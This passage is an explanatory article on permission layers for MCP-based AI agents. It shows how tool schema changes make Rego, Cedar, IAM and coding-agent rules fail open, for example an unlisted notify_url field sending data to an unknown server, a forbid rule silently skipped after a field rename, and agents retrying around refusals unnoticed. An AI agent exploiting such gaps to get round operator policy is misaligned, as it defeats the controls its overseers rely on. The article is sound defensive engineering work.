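# Fail-closed permission checks for AI agents when tool interfaces change

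## How an agent's tool call gets permission, and what failing closed means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by reading a file or sending a message. Each action is a call to a tool, which is a function that a program offers with a name, a plain-language description and a tool schema. The tool schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. Tool authors usually write it in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing the structure of data.

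The permission layer is the software between the model and the tool that allows, refuses or holds each call. It applies a policy, the written rules about which calls may go through, and relies on approvals, which record a person's or organisation's consent to an agent's use of a tool. People write policies and give approvals with one version of the tool in mind, but the tool's owner keeps changing it. The permission layer may then receive a call that uses an argument added after the approval, and it must still allow, refuse or hold that call.

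Many of these calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that defines how servers offer tools to agents and how agents call them.

### One call from start to finish

Take an invented tool, `share_file`, which a document-storage company offers through its MCP server. It gives another person access to a file, and it has this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
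    "file_id":   { "type": "string" },
    "recipient": { "type": "string" },
    "public":    { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["file_id", "recipient"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The caller must supply `file_id` and `recipient`, an email address. The true/false field `public` is optional, and when it is true, anyone with the link can open the file. The last line makes the schema a closed object, which rejects fields it does not list. Objects are open by default, so extra fields are valid unless `additionalProperties` rules them out, according to JSON Schema's *object* reference. The weather tool used as the stock example in the MCP specification is open, so a call to it could include any number of fields besides `location` and still be valid.

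The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, has a two-rule policy for `share_file`. The policy permits the call if `recipient` ends in `@example.com`, the operator's own domain, and forbids it if `public` is true. If both rules match, the policy forbids the call.

A user now asks the agent to share the budget with Ana. Before the model can do anything, the client (the part of the agent application that talks to the server) has to learn which tools exist, so it sends a `tools/list` request. The server answers with its definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition holds the tool's name, description and input schema, and may add a display title, icons, an output schema and some annotations about the tool's behaviour. The application puts these definitions in front of the model as text. On the strength of that text the model picks `share_file` and writes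 a name and arguments:

```json
{ "name": "share_file",
  "arguments": { "file_id": "f-2081", "recipient": "ana@example.com" } }
```

The call is still pending, meaning the model has written it but the tool has not executed it. The permission layer checks the call and allows it because the recipient is in the right domain and there is no `public` field. The client then sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request, the server runs its own code, and the result goes back to the model.

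The layer could also have held the call for a person to confirm. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the user the arguments before sending them. The tool can change while the call waits for the person's answer.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the model's output as a proposal that the surrounding system must still approve or reject. It separates the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules, from the policy enforcement point, which can stop the call. One program can do both jobs, but even a correct decision cannot stop a call that reaches the tool by a route the enforcement point does not cover.

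The same review lists at least six places where builders can put the enforcement point: next to the model, in the runtime that coordinates the agent's steps, in a wrapper around the tool, at a gateway in front of the server, in an operating-system sandbox, or inside the service that holds the resource. A check near the model has rich information about the task but little power to stop anything, while a check near the resource has that power but often can identify only whose credential came with the request. The company that owns `share_file` will probably update its internal checks when it changes the tool's interface, but a wrapper or gateway belongs to someone else, who may not hear about the change.

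### Who controls which part

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides an agent system into a host, which is the application the user runs, the clients inside it, and the servers. According to the MCP architecture page, the host is responsible for security policy, consent and the user's authorization decisions, and each client connects to exactly one server. Servers may be local processes or remote services. One of the design principles listed on the page is that "Servers and clients evolve independently."

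The operator controls the host, the permission layer and the choice of model, while the server's owner controls the tool's name, description, schema and code, and when any of these change. The protocol does not require the owner to ask before making a change; the specification provides only that the set of tools "MAY change over time". Asking would also be impractical, since a public server may have users its owner doesn't know about. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes servers as ordinary software packages with new releases every few days. An operator who installs such a package locally can decline to upgrade, but a remote service usually has no old version to stay on.

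Clients may not learn right away that a tool has changed. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one, but only to clients that have subscribed to them. The notice says only that the list of tools has changed, so the client must fetch the list again and compare. Clients may also keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this period as a hint, not a guarantee. The server may change its tools before the period ends, and a client that fails to fetch a fresh list may keep using the stale one. The model and the permission layer can therefore both use a definition for a while after the server has dropped it. The `tools/call` request does not reveal the mismatch, because it includes the tool's name and arguments but not the version of the schema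 that the model read.

MCP has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is still the one somebody approved, as the threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) points out. Operators can add this check by pinning, which binds an approval to one exact tool definition, usually by its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text), so that any change voids the approval. Pinning is uncommon in the eight MCP clients and scanners that Ameur and colleagues surveyed. They found none that demonstrably asks for a new approval when a tool's schema comes to accept more than before, though they could not determine what two of them do.

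A permission check can't rely on a server's own description of its tool, because the description may be false. Annotations let a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a client may use the label to decide whether to ask for confirmation. But the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol warn on the protocol's blog that a server "can claim `readOnlyHint: true` and delete your files anyway". They advise client developers to rely on deterministic controls, such as a sandbox or an authorization layer, for real guarantees.

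### A valid call and a permitted call

Validating a call means checking that the required arguments are present, the types match, and a closed object has no extra fields. Authorizing a call means deciding whether this agent may take this action with these values. MCP separately requires servers to validate all inputs and to implement access controls.

A call can pass either the schema check or the policy check and fail the other. A call to `share_file` with the recipient `sam@rival.example` is valid under the schema, which requires a string, but the policy does not permit it. A call with Ana's address and no `file_id` satisfies both policy rules, but the server will reject it as malformed. Surapani and colleagues give a harder case, in which an email call passes every type check although its body contains customer data from a different task, which no schema written in terms of strings and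 numbers will catch.

Authentication establishes only who is calling, so an agent with a genuine credential can still make a call that nobody authorized.

In Ameur and colleagues' notation, [*S*] is the set of calls that schema *S* accepts, and *P* is the policy, a condition that is either true or false of a call. Under the combined test, the client admits a call *x* only if *x* ∈ [*S*] and *P* holds on the effective values of *x*. An argument's effective value is the value given in the call or, if there is none, the default that the schema declares. If the schema declares no default either, the effective value is a special marker, ⊥, which stands for "server decides". In the call that shares the budget with Ana, `public` is missing and has no declared default, so its effective value is ⊥. A policy author has to say whether ⊥ is acceptable. The marker is distinct from `null`, which in JSON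 is a value that a caller sends. A call with `public` set to `null` would fail validation here, because `null` is neither true nor false.

### Deny by default and failing closed

Under deny by default, a system refuses any request that no policy expressly permits. The classic statement of this rule is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They call it the principle of fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. The designer must justify each access that the system allows, and the system refuses any access the designer forgot to consider.

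They support the principle by arguing that somebody will overlook something in any large system. An oversight in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas an oversight in one that lists what to forbid tends to let something through, which people may never notice in normal use. The policy for `share_file` contains a rule of each kind.

A refusal gives early warning only if somebody notices it. An employee who cannot open a file will complain, but an agent gets an error message. The MCP specification encourages clients to pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. If the permission layer reports refusals the same way, the agent may work around one without anyone knowing. An operator who wants the early warning therefore has to record refusals and read them.

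A second principle from the same tutorial, complete mediation, requires a check of every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because saved results must be updated whenever authority changes. A stored approval for an agent tool is a saved result, and what it allows can change even when nobody on the operator's side has edited the approval.

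A permission layer fails closed if it refuses a tool call when it cannot reach a decision, and fails open if it permits the call. Deny by default covers a different case, in which the layer has evaluated the policy and found no rule that permits the call. Suppose the policy engine runs as a separate service and does not respond within two seconds, so there is no decision to apply. If the surrounding code then lets the call run, the layer fails open, however strict the engine's rules are.

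MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the flaw as a design that, on an error or failure, falls back to a less secure state than others available. That definition fits a policy service that does not respond, but it fits changing tools less well because a new schema need not cause any error. A permission layer needs the information to decide about each call, and it may lack that information even when every component is running normally.

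### Five changes to one tool

The storage company now revises `share_file`. Each of these changes is made to the original version, and the object stays closed in A, B, C and E.

- Change A: the company adds an optional argument, `notify_url`, a web address to which the server sends a message about the share.
- Change B: `public` disappears and `visibility`, likewise optional, takes its place, with the values `private`, `team` and `anyone`.
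- Change C: `recipient` may be either a string or a list of strings.
- Change D: the server used to treat an omitted `public` as false and now treats it as true. The schema stays exactly as it was.
- Change E: `file_id` gets a maximum length.

Software developers usually ask whether such a revision breaks existing callers. A schema change is backward-compatible if every call that was valid before is still valid, or [*S*] ⊆ [*S*′], where *S*′ is the new schema. A and C are backward-compatible. B is not, because a call that sets `public` now fails, and neither is E, because a long `file_id` that used to pass now fails.

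A permission check has to compare the schemas the other way, from new to old. A change widens the tool if the agent can now pass a value it couldn't pass before, or omit an argument it previously had to include. Changes A, B and C widen the tool, while E only narrows it. B therefore breaks old calls and allows new ones in the same release. An added field widens the schema only if the object is closed. If the object were open, the agent could already have sent a `notify_url`, and change A would have done little more than tell the model that the field exists.

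A widening matters more when it involves an authority-bearing argument, which is one whose value decides what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts, or how code runs. All three original arguments of `share_file` qualify, as do `notify_url` and `visibility`. Ameur and colleagues would not normally classify a page-size limit or a search filter as authority-bearing. The classification depends on what the tool does with the value, and the field's name is only a clue.

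None of the terms that compare schemas covers Change D, because the schema stays the same. When a call omits `public`, the effective value is ⊥ ("server decides") both before and after the change, but the server now uses a different value. The hash of the tool definition also stays the same.

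## How often tool interfaces change, and in what ways

MCP dates only from late 2024, so agent tools have a short history. Researchers have studied software libraries and web APIs for much longer, where one party also changes an interface that other people's programs depend on. Most of that research is about whether old calls still work, so it offers only indirect evidence of how often a change widens an interface.

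### Software libraries

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes, which are changes to a shared code library's interface or behaviour that make existing programs fail. The studies cover Java, JavaScript and Python packages, web APIs and Linux distributions. Maintenance and design improvements account for more breaking changes than new features do, so a release that adds no features may still break programs that use the library.

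Library owners usually signal such changes through semantic versioning, a convention for version numbers like 2.4.1. Owners should raise the first number (a major release) when old code may fail, the second (a minor release) when they add features that leave old calls working, and the third (a patch) when they make only compatible bug fixes. Chen and colleagues conclude that owners systematically violate the convention and that users put off upgrades as a result.

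Two large studies counted breaking changes in minor and patch releases, which ought to be safe. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, compared the compiled code of successive releases across 119,879 upgrades in Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries. They found breaking changes in 20.1% of minor and patch releases. For the Go language, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem*, found them in 28.6% overall, with 37.9% for minor releases and 25.1% for patches. Both datasets are some years old, and both show compliance with semantic versioning improving. In Maven Central, the share of minor and patch releases with breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. The share of Go upgrades that followed semantic versioning rose from 63.7% in September 2018 to 92.2% in March 2023.

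Breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the 293,817 client programs that Ochoa and colleagues checked, mostly because the changes were in parts of the library that no client used. In Go, only 3.1% of breaking changes affected client code, but as many as a third of client programs may use something that broke.

These low figures may not apply to agents. A conventional client program calls only the library functions its programmer chose, but a model reads a tool's current definition and can use any argument in it, including one the owner added yesterday.

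Both teams compared only declared interfaces. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?*, looked for functions that kept the same signature (the name, arguments and return type) but behaved differently. Their tool analysed 546 pairs of releases from 21 popular Java libraries. In minor releases, 1.04% of functions had an incompatible signature, while another 4.06% had the old signature and new behaviour. For patches the figures were 0.38% and 1.10%. Counting both kinds, 64.42% of minor releases and 33.83% of patches affected at least one function. Those last two figures are less alarming than they look, because each pair contained about 3,000 functions on average, and in a separate trial nearly a fifth of the tool's alarms were false. But behaviour changes that left the signature intact clearly outnumbered incompatible signature changes. Ordinary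 tests are not much help either, since existing unit tests caught only 13 of 126 known cases in earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite.

The breakage figures are one reason for a permission layer not to let an approval stand just because the version number marks a release as compatible. Another is that the versioning convention lets owners change anything while the version begins with 0, and half of the Go releases that Li and colleagues examined were still at that stage. The main reason would apply even if every owner followed the convention perfectly, because the number only indicates whether users' old calls will still work. The storage company would be right to publish Change A, the new `notify_url` argument, as a minor release, even though it widens the tool.

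### Web APIs

A program calls a web API over a network, much as an agent calls a remote MCP server, and the API's owner can change the running service at any time. Many owners describe their APIs in OpenAPI, a standard machine-readable format that lists an API's paths (the addresses programs call) and the arguments each accepts. Researchers can therefore compare two versions of an API much as they would compare two tool schemas.

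Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, sorted 506,273 changes from 3,075 APIs with public GitHub histories into 195 types. The most common was a new path, roughly equivalent to a new tool, which owners added at least once in 2,182 of the APIs. They added an optional request parameter in 1,343 APIs and an optional request body field in 1,019. In 1,211, they removed a path without first marking it as deprecated. The number of APIs is a better guide to how common a change is than the number of changes, because one API can contribute many. For example, new allowed values for a request field appear 15,853 times but in only 324 APIs. The most frequent breaking change was a new data type for a response field, which may confuse an agent but does not change what the agent can request.

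Version numbers were a poor guide to whether a change was breaking. Of the 2,148 APIs with at least one breaking change, only 517 had owners who always raised the major version number when they made one. Removing a path is clearly a breaking change, yet owners did it in 629 minor and 557 patch upgrades, compared with 246 major ones. These figures are generous to owners, because Serbout and Pautasso treated as harmless the roughly one-third of all changes that break some client programs but not others. The sample probably favours careful owners too. From an initial 270,578 APIs, the researchers kept only those with at least ten valid commits, at least one new version, and semantic version numbers throughout.

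How often breaking changes occur depends a good deal on how they are counted. In the 2024 data, compatible changes outnumber breaking ones. Serbout's doctoral thesis, *Web API Design and Evolution* (2025), reports 2.44 times as many breaking changes as non-breaking ones. Counting the ambiguous third of the 2024 changes as breaking would bring the ratio of breaking to compatible changes much closer to Serbout's, at about 1.8 to 1.

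Many APIs do not follow semantic versioning. *How Are Web APIs Versioned in Practice?* covers 603,293 API descriptions from 2015 to 2023 and reports more than 50 formats for the version identifier. Some encode the release date or the stage of development, which does not show whether a new version is compatible with the previous one.

Additions may also reach client programs without a new version. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) reports interviews with 17 practitioners about how they change the interfaces between services. All 17 create a new version for a breaking change, and they add compatible changes, such as extra fields in a message, to the current version. The addresses that other programs call contain only the major version number. An owner with these habits would add `notify_url` without changing the address.

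### Changes to MCP tools

The most detailed evidence on agent tools comes from *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which traces the history of MCP servers and tests how models cope when servers change. The history covers 515 working servers from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, with 9,273 published versions and 6,436 distinct tools. By the latest version, owners had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. The average number of tools, the number of arguments and the length of descriptions all grew. Liu and colleagues tracked changes by each server's sequence of releases rather than by date, so the 54.6% is not a yearly rate.

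The researchers also tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute much of the decline to failed deployments after incompatible changes, though their evidence is the type of error message they received.

The changes fall into 18 patterns. The same six are the commonest on npm and on Smithery:

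- a reworded tool description
- a new tool
- a reworded argument description
- a new optional argument
- a replacement for an existing tool
- a reworded tool description together with a new optional argument

On npm, the most common changes are reworded tool descriptions and new tools. Server owners on Smithery more often adjust arguments and their descriptions, perhaps to keep a running service stable. Less common changes include new required arguments, removed arguments, stricter or looser constraints, and arguments that switch between required and optional.

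Rewording a description does not change which calls a schema accepts, so 32.5% is probably well above the share of tools whose accepted calls changed. The researchers also did not examine which changes widened a tool. Ameur and colleagues did, and found that 412 of 580 backward-compatible schema changes across 604 releases of 39 servers widened a tool.

Old versions of MCP servers often no longer run, because the services and packages they relied on have changed or gone. For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model write new versions. They turned the patterns into eleven mutation operators, each an instruction to make one kind of edit:

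- Four operators work on whole tools. They add a tool, replace one with an updated version, remove one and move its essential behaviour elsewhere, or add one and rewrite the descriptions of related tools to fit.
- Four work on arguments. They add a few optional arguments, alter constraints, types or required status, prune arguments of little value, or add and remove arguments while updating the tool's description.
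- Three work on descriptions alone: the tool's, the arguments', or both.

In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 picked an operator and edited a server's source code, with instructions to keep its existing functions working. DeepSeek-Chat wrote test cases to check the edited server. The benchmark contains 123 servers with 1,272 tools, and 201 tasks that take 4.37 tool calls on average. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers, then with the servers after three and five rounds of edits. DeepSeek-Chat rated how fully each model completed each task on a scale from 1 to 10. Seven of the twelve scored as follows.

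| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

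The three strongest models started with nearly equal scores, and of these only Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to its starting score. The weakest models' scores barely changed, mainly because they were already failing most of the tasks. All twelve models were released by April 2026 and newer ones have since appeared, so the size of the drop may already be out of date.

Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average. Adding a tool and rewriting its neighbours lowered them by 0.90, and rewording a tool description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13, and pruning arguments or replacing a tool raised them very slightly. These figures are rough because, when a server had undergone several kinds of change, the researchers split the effect evenly among them.

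For a permission layer, the kind of error matters more than the size of the drop. Planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, but malformed calls and wrong choices of tool did not rise significantly. The models still wrote mostly valid calls, so a schema check would have flagged few of them. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it requested all tickets between the two cities and got full marks. After the edits, the description of the departure argument mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations, and scored 5. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the new wording, which changed the values the agent sent.

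Some of the drop may come from the study's design. The researchers kept only tasks that had passed a trial run with the original servers, which favors those versions. They also left out servers that need a key from an outside service, although companies maintain many of these and update them more often. As a check, they ran 86 tasks on 50 real older versions of MCP servers. Scores were 12.3% lower than on current versions for GPT-5.4, 11.7% lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, presumably because the researchers had built the tasks around current versions. So agents do worse when their tools differ from the ones a task assumes, whether those tools are older or newer.

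### Changes in the MCP registry

The official MCP registry is a public list in which applications can look up servers by name. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the earliest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each record's description, software packages and remote endpoints (the network addresses that receive calls) with those in the next record. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had a silent change, which Kraishan defines as one where the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes.

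Much of this silent drift is rewording, since 36.4% of the servers changed their description. In a rarer but more serious change, about 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name in the registry but moved their endpoint to a different host. The protocol does not notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness in an automated scan of their source code, although Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them correct.

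Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, with 120 observations of 19,099 servers. On average, 11.9% of the records present at the start of a 30-day period changed during it, but the description, a blurb of at most 100 characters, changed in only 3.3%. Among servers that appeared in enough observations to judge, 75.2% never changed, and the 5% with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total.

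A daily rate of change is a bad basis for forecasts because a few servers change repeatedly. About 1.5% of records changed on a typical day, which compounds to 35.8% of servers changing within a month, three times the true figure. New servers change most often. In one group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

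The two studies report different shares of servers that change, mostly because they divide by different totals. Kraishan's 51.1% is a share of only the servers with more than one version. The servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data.

Both studies observed registry records, not tool schemas. The registry does not version tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 records contains one. The storage company could add `notify_url` to `share_file` without changing its registry entry, and an operator who watched only the registry would miss the change. The three-quarters of servers with stable records therefore do not necessarily have stable tools.

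### Changes to the protocol

The protocol that carries tool calls is also changing. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake between client and server, along with the session identifier that came with it. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how many servers had adopted these changes. They drew 1,000 remote endpoints at random from the official registry and sent each one a request in the new style and one in the old. They did this on 24 October and again on 24 November, without logging in or calling any tool.

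In October, 626 of the endpoints showed which style they supported, and in November, 549 did. Most of the others required a login or could not be reached. Among those that showed their style, the share supporting only the old one fell from 79.7% in October to 72.9% in November. Across the whole panel, the number of endpoints with any sign of the new style rose from 127 to 149. An earlier survey, about four weeks after the revision, had found the new style in 3 of 188 servers.

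Much of this modest rise came from one domain. Of the 422 endpoints that showed only the old style in October and whose style could still be determined in November, 27 had added the new style, 16 of them under that domain. In October, those 16 and one other had responded to the new-style request by requiring credentials, so they may already have supported the new style. None of the 422 had dropped the old style.

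A permission layer in front of many remote servers will therefore have to read both styles for some time. If it can read only one, it will receive requests it cannot interpret and must refuse them to fail closed. The revision also lets a server offer different tools depending on the capabilities the client declares in each request. Wang and colleagues tried two such declarations, and every endpoint that answered (95 in October and 108 in November) returned the same tool names for both. They did not compare the schemas.

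### Change types and the five examples

Four of the five changes to `share_file` have counterparts in these histories. The exception is change D, where the server treats an omitted `public` differently but the schema stays the same. No study that compares only schemas or registry records shows this kind of change, but *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports a similar case in DBHub, an MCP server for databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 carries out a call that alters the database, while version 0.22.6 rejects the same call, even though the schema did not change.

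The table matches types of change to the examples. "Common" marks the six leading patterns in Liu and colleagues' history of MCP servers, and "less common" marks the other twelve. The last column shows how many of Serbout and Pautasso's 3,075 APIs had the change at least once.

| Change | Example | MCP servers | Web APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional argument added | A | Common | 1,343 (parameters); 1,019 (body fields) |
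| Argument removed and another added | B | Removal less common; addition common | 678 (removal of a path parameter) |
| Type or allowed values widened | C | Less common | 324 (new allowed value in a body field) |
| Behaviour changed, schema unchanged | D | Not measured | Not measured |
| Limit or allowed values tightened | E | Less common | 223 (allowed value removed from a body field) |
| Required argument added | None | Less common | 339 (body fields) |
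| Required argument made optional | None | Less common | 257 (body fields); 161 (parameters) |
| Tool or path added | None | Common | 2,182 |
| Tool or path removed | None | Replacement common; plain removal less common | 1,211 |
| Description reworded | None | Common | Not counted |
| Endpoint moved to another host | None | 4.2% of multi-version servers in Kraishan's census | Not counted |

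## How a permission check fails open after an interface change

The histories of libraries, web APIs and MCP servers record how many times interfaces changed, but they don't show what happened to permission checks written for the older interface. After a change, a permission layer may evaluate its policy without error and still permit a call that the policy's author would have refused. The rule that should have stopped the call may also never run, because the program that applies it has crashed or is looking for the tool under another name.

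Changes A, B and C to `share_file` affect the operator's two rules differently. Here are those rules in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that other programs query for policy decisions:

```rego
package share_file

default allow := false

allow if {
    endswith(input.recipient, "@example.com")
    not forbidden
}

forbidden if input.public == true
```

`input` contains the call's arguments. `allow` is true only if both lines inside the braces are true, and `not forbidden` is true whenever OPA cannot establish that `forbidden` is true. With the original tool, OPA correctly allows the call that shares the budget with Ana and refuses a call that shares it with `sam@rival.example` or sets `public` to true.

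### A field that no rule mentions

Change A adds the optional argument `notify_url`. Suppose the agent shares the budget with Ana and sets `notify_url` to a web address from a document, and the address points to a server the operator doesn't know. The recipient passes the test and `public` is missing, as usual, so `allow` is true. The storage company's server then sends a message about the share to that address. No error occurs, and OPA logs an ordinary permitted call.

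Deny by default does not block this call, because the default applies to the call as a whole rather than to each argument. The line `default allow := false` takes effect only when no `allow` rule matches, and one matched here. An `allow` rule that tests one argument accepts any value of every other argument, including arguments added after the rule was written.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a published example with the same gap. It explains how to control agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, with rules written in the policy language Cedar. The example rule permits a user named John to process refunds when `context.input.amount` is less than 500. If the refund tool gained an optional `payee_account` parameter, the rule would still permit John's agent to send $400 to any account. The rule also wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500,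 since the stated requirement is "$500 or less", but John would soon report that mistake.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write a rule that refuses a call or asks for confirmation based on a single parameter, but not one that allows the call. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, one acceptable value does not show that the rest of the call is safe.

To stop Change A, a permission layer has to refuse arguments that the approved version of the schema did not list. The `share_file` schema is a closed object, so validating against the approved version would reject `notify_url`. A client that has fetched the new definition and validates against it will accept the call, because the new definition lists `notify_url`.

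### A prohibition on a field that the agent no longer sends

In Change B, the storage company replaces `public` with `visibility`. The agent now sends Ana's address and sets `visibility` to `anyone`, so anyone with the link can open the budget. The operator forbade this outcome, but the prohibition tests `public`, which is no longer in the call.

In Rego, a reference to a missing field is undefined, which is neither true nor false. `input.public == true` is therefore undefined, and so is `forbidden`. OPA treats `not forbidden` as true in that case, so `allow` becomes true.

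Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends the `default` keyword for access control, so that `allow` is false rather than undefined when a field is missing. This default protects against a missing field in a permit. For example, if Change B had removed `recipient`, the test on it would have been undefined and `allow` would have stayed false. The default doesn't protect against a missing field in a prohibition, because there the missing field makes `allow` true.

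If a policy sets no default for `allow`, OPA returns no result for a call that matches no `allow` rule. A wrapper that blocks calls only when the result is `false` would let that call through.

Rego authors can also give a missing field a default value. An example in Open Policy Agent's language reference sets a missing role to `guest`, which is not on its list of allowed roles, so a request without a role fails the test. This works because every legitimate request in the example has a role, but legitimate calls to `share_file` usually leave out `public`. If the operator treated a missing `public` as true, OPA would refuse the call that shares the budget with Ana. Policy authors therefore tend to write prohibitions on optional arguments so that a missing value passes, and for the same reason those prohibitions stop working once the tool no longer has the argument.

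Cedar reaches the same result through an error. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present it as an authorization language that is meant to be expressive, fast, safe and analyzable. The operator's rules look like this in Cedar:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"share_file", resource)
when { context.input.recipient like "*@example.com" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"share_file", resource)
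when { context.input.public == true };
```

According to Cedar's security guide, Cedar denies a request unless at least one `permit` policy evaluates to true, and a single `forbid` policy that evaluates to true overrides every `permit`. Under its skip-on-error semantics, Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error and decides using the rest.

Reading a missing attribute is an error in Cedar. If the error occurs in a `permit`, Cedar skips that policy, and the request fails unless another `permit` applies. If it occurs in a `forbid`, Cedar skips the prohibition, and any matching `permit` lets the request through. After Change B, the `forbid` above produces an error on every call. It already did so on every call that left out `public`, including the first call to Ana, so an operator reading the error log will see the same kind of error as before. Changing the condition to `context.input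 has public && context.input.public == true` removes the error, but the condition is then false, so the call still goes through.

Skip-on-error keeps a faulty `forbid` from blocking all the calls it covers. Without it, in an organisation where many teams write policies, one team's mistake could stop another team's work. But people usually write a `forbid` for something they particularly want to prevent, and skip-on-error removes that prohibition as soon as the policy no longer fits the tool.

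Cedar's validator can catch some of this before any call arrives by comparing a policy with a schema of the attributes that requests will contain. In the example from Cedar's validation guide, a policy misspells `isActive` as `isAcctive` and compares a username with a number. Cedar cannot detect either mistake from the policy alone. If the operator reran the validator with the schema from Change B, it would report that `public` no longer exists. It would report no error after Change A, because every attribute used in the policy still exists.

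AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM), the permission system for Amazon's cloud, treats missing values differently. Its conditions test keys that AWS attaches to a request, such as a tag on the user's account, not the arguments of an agent's tool. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, when the key is absent, a positive test is false but a negated test such as `StringNotLike` is true. In an example from AWS, a statement allows users to manage access keys if their job-category tag has a certain value, and IAM refuses a user without the tag. If the condition were instead "the job category is not contractor", a user without the tag would pass.

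The table shows the outcome in each language when a rule tests a missing field. The first two rows apply when no other rule permits the call, and the last two apply when another rule does.

| Rule | Rego (`==`, `!=`) | Cedar (`==`, `!=`) | AWS IAM (`StringEquals`, `StringNotEquals`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit if the field equals a value | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Permit if the field differs from a value | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
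| Forbid if the field equals a value | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forbid if the field differs from a value | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

In Rego and Cedar, a rule that compares a missing field doesn't apply. If the rule was a permit, the request is refused, but if it was a prohibition, the request is allowed. IAM does the reverse for negated tests, so a permit fails open and a prohibition fails closed. Translating a policy from IAM to Cedar line by line can therefore turn a prohibition that failed closed into one that fails open.

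In Rego, two expressions that most readers would take for the same test give different results when `x` is missing: `input.x != "a"` is undefined, but `not input.x == "a"` is true.

Coding agents have simpler rule languages with similar gaps. In Claude Code, a parameter rule never matches a call that omits the parameter. For example, the rule `Agent(model:*)` matches any explicit choice of model for a subagent (a second agent that the first one starts), but not a call that leaves `model` unset. A parameter rule also cannot match a field inside an object or list. If a tool's owner moved `public` into a new `options` object, a rule on `public` would stop matching even though the agent still sent the value.

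When Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips any MCP tool rule that contains parentheses, which includes every rule that tests a parameter. It lists the skipped rules in a dialog at the start of an interactive session and in the output of a diagnostic command, but nobody sees the dialog when an agent runs unattended. To enforce a deny rule of this kind, the user has to pass it on the command line.

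Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, lets users match a pattern against the JSON text of a tool call's arguments. If an argument is renamed, a pattern that contains the old name will not match a call that uses the new one, so the *Tools reference* lists each tool's argument names for people who write these patterns.

### A value of a different type

Change C allows `recipient` to be a string or a list of strings. The agent sends the budget to a list that contains Ana's address and `sam@rival.example`.

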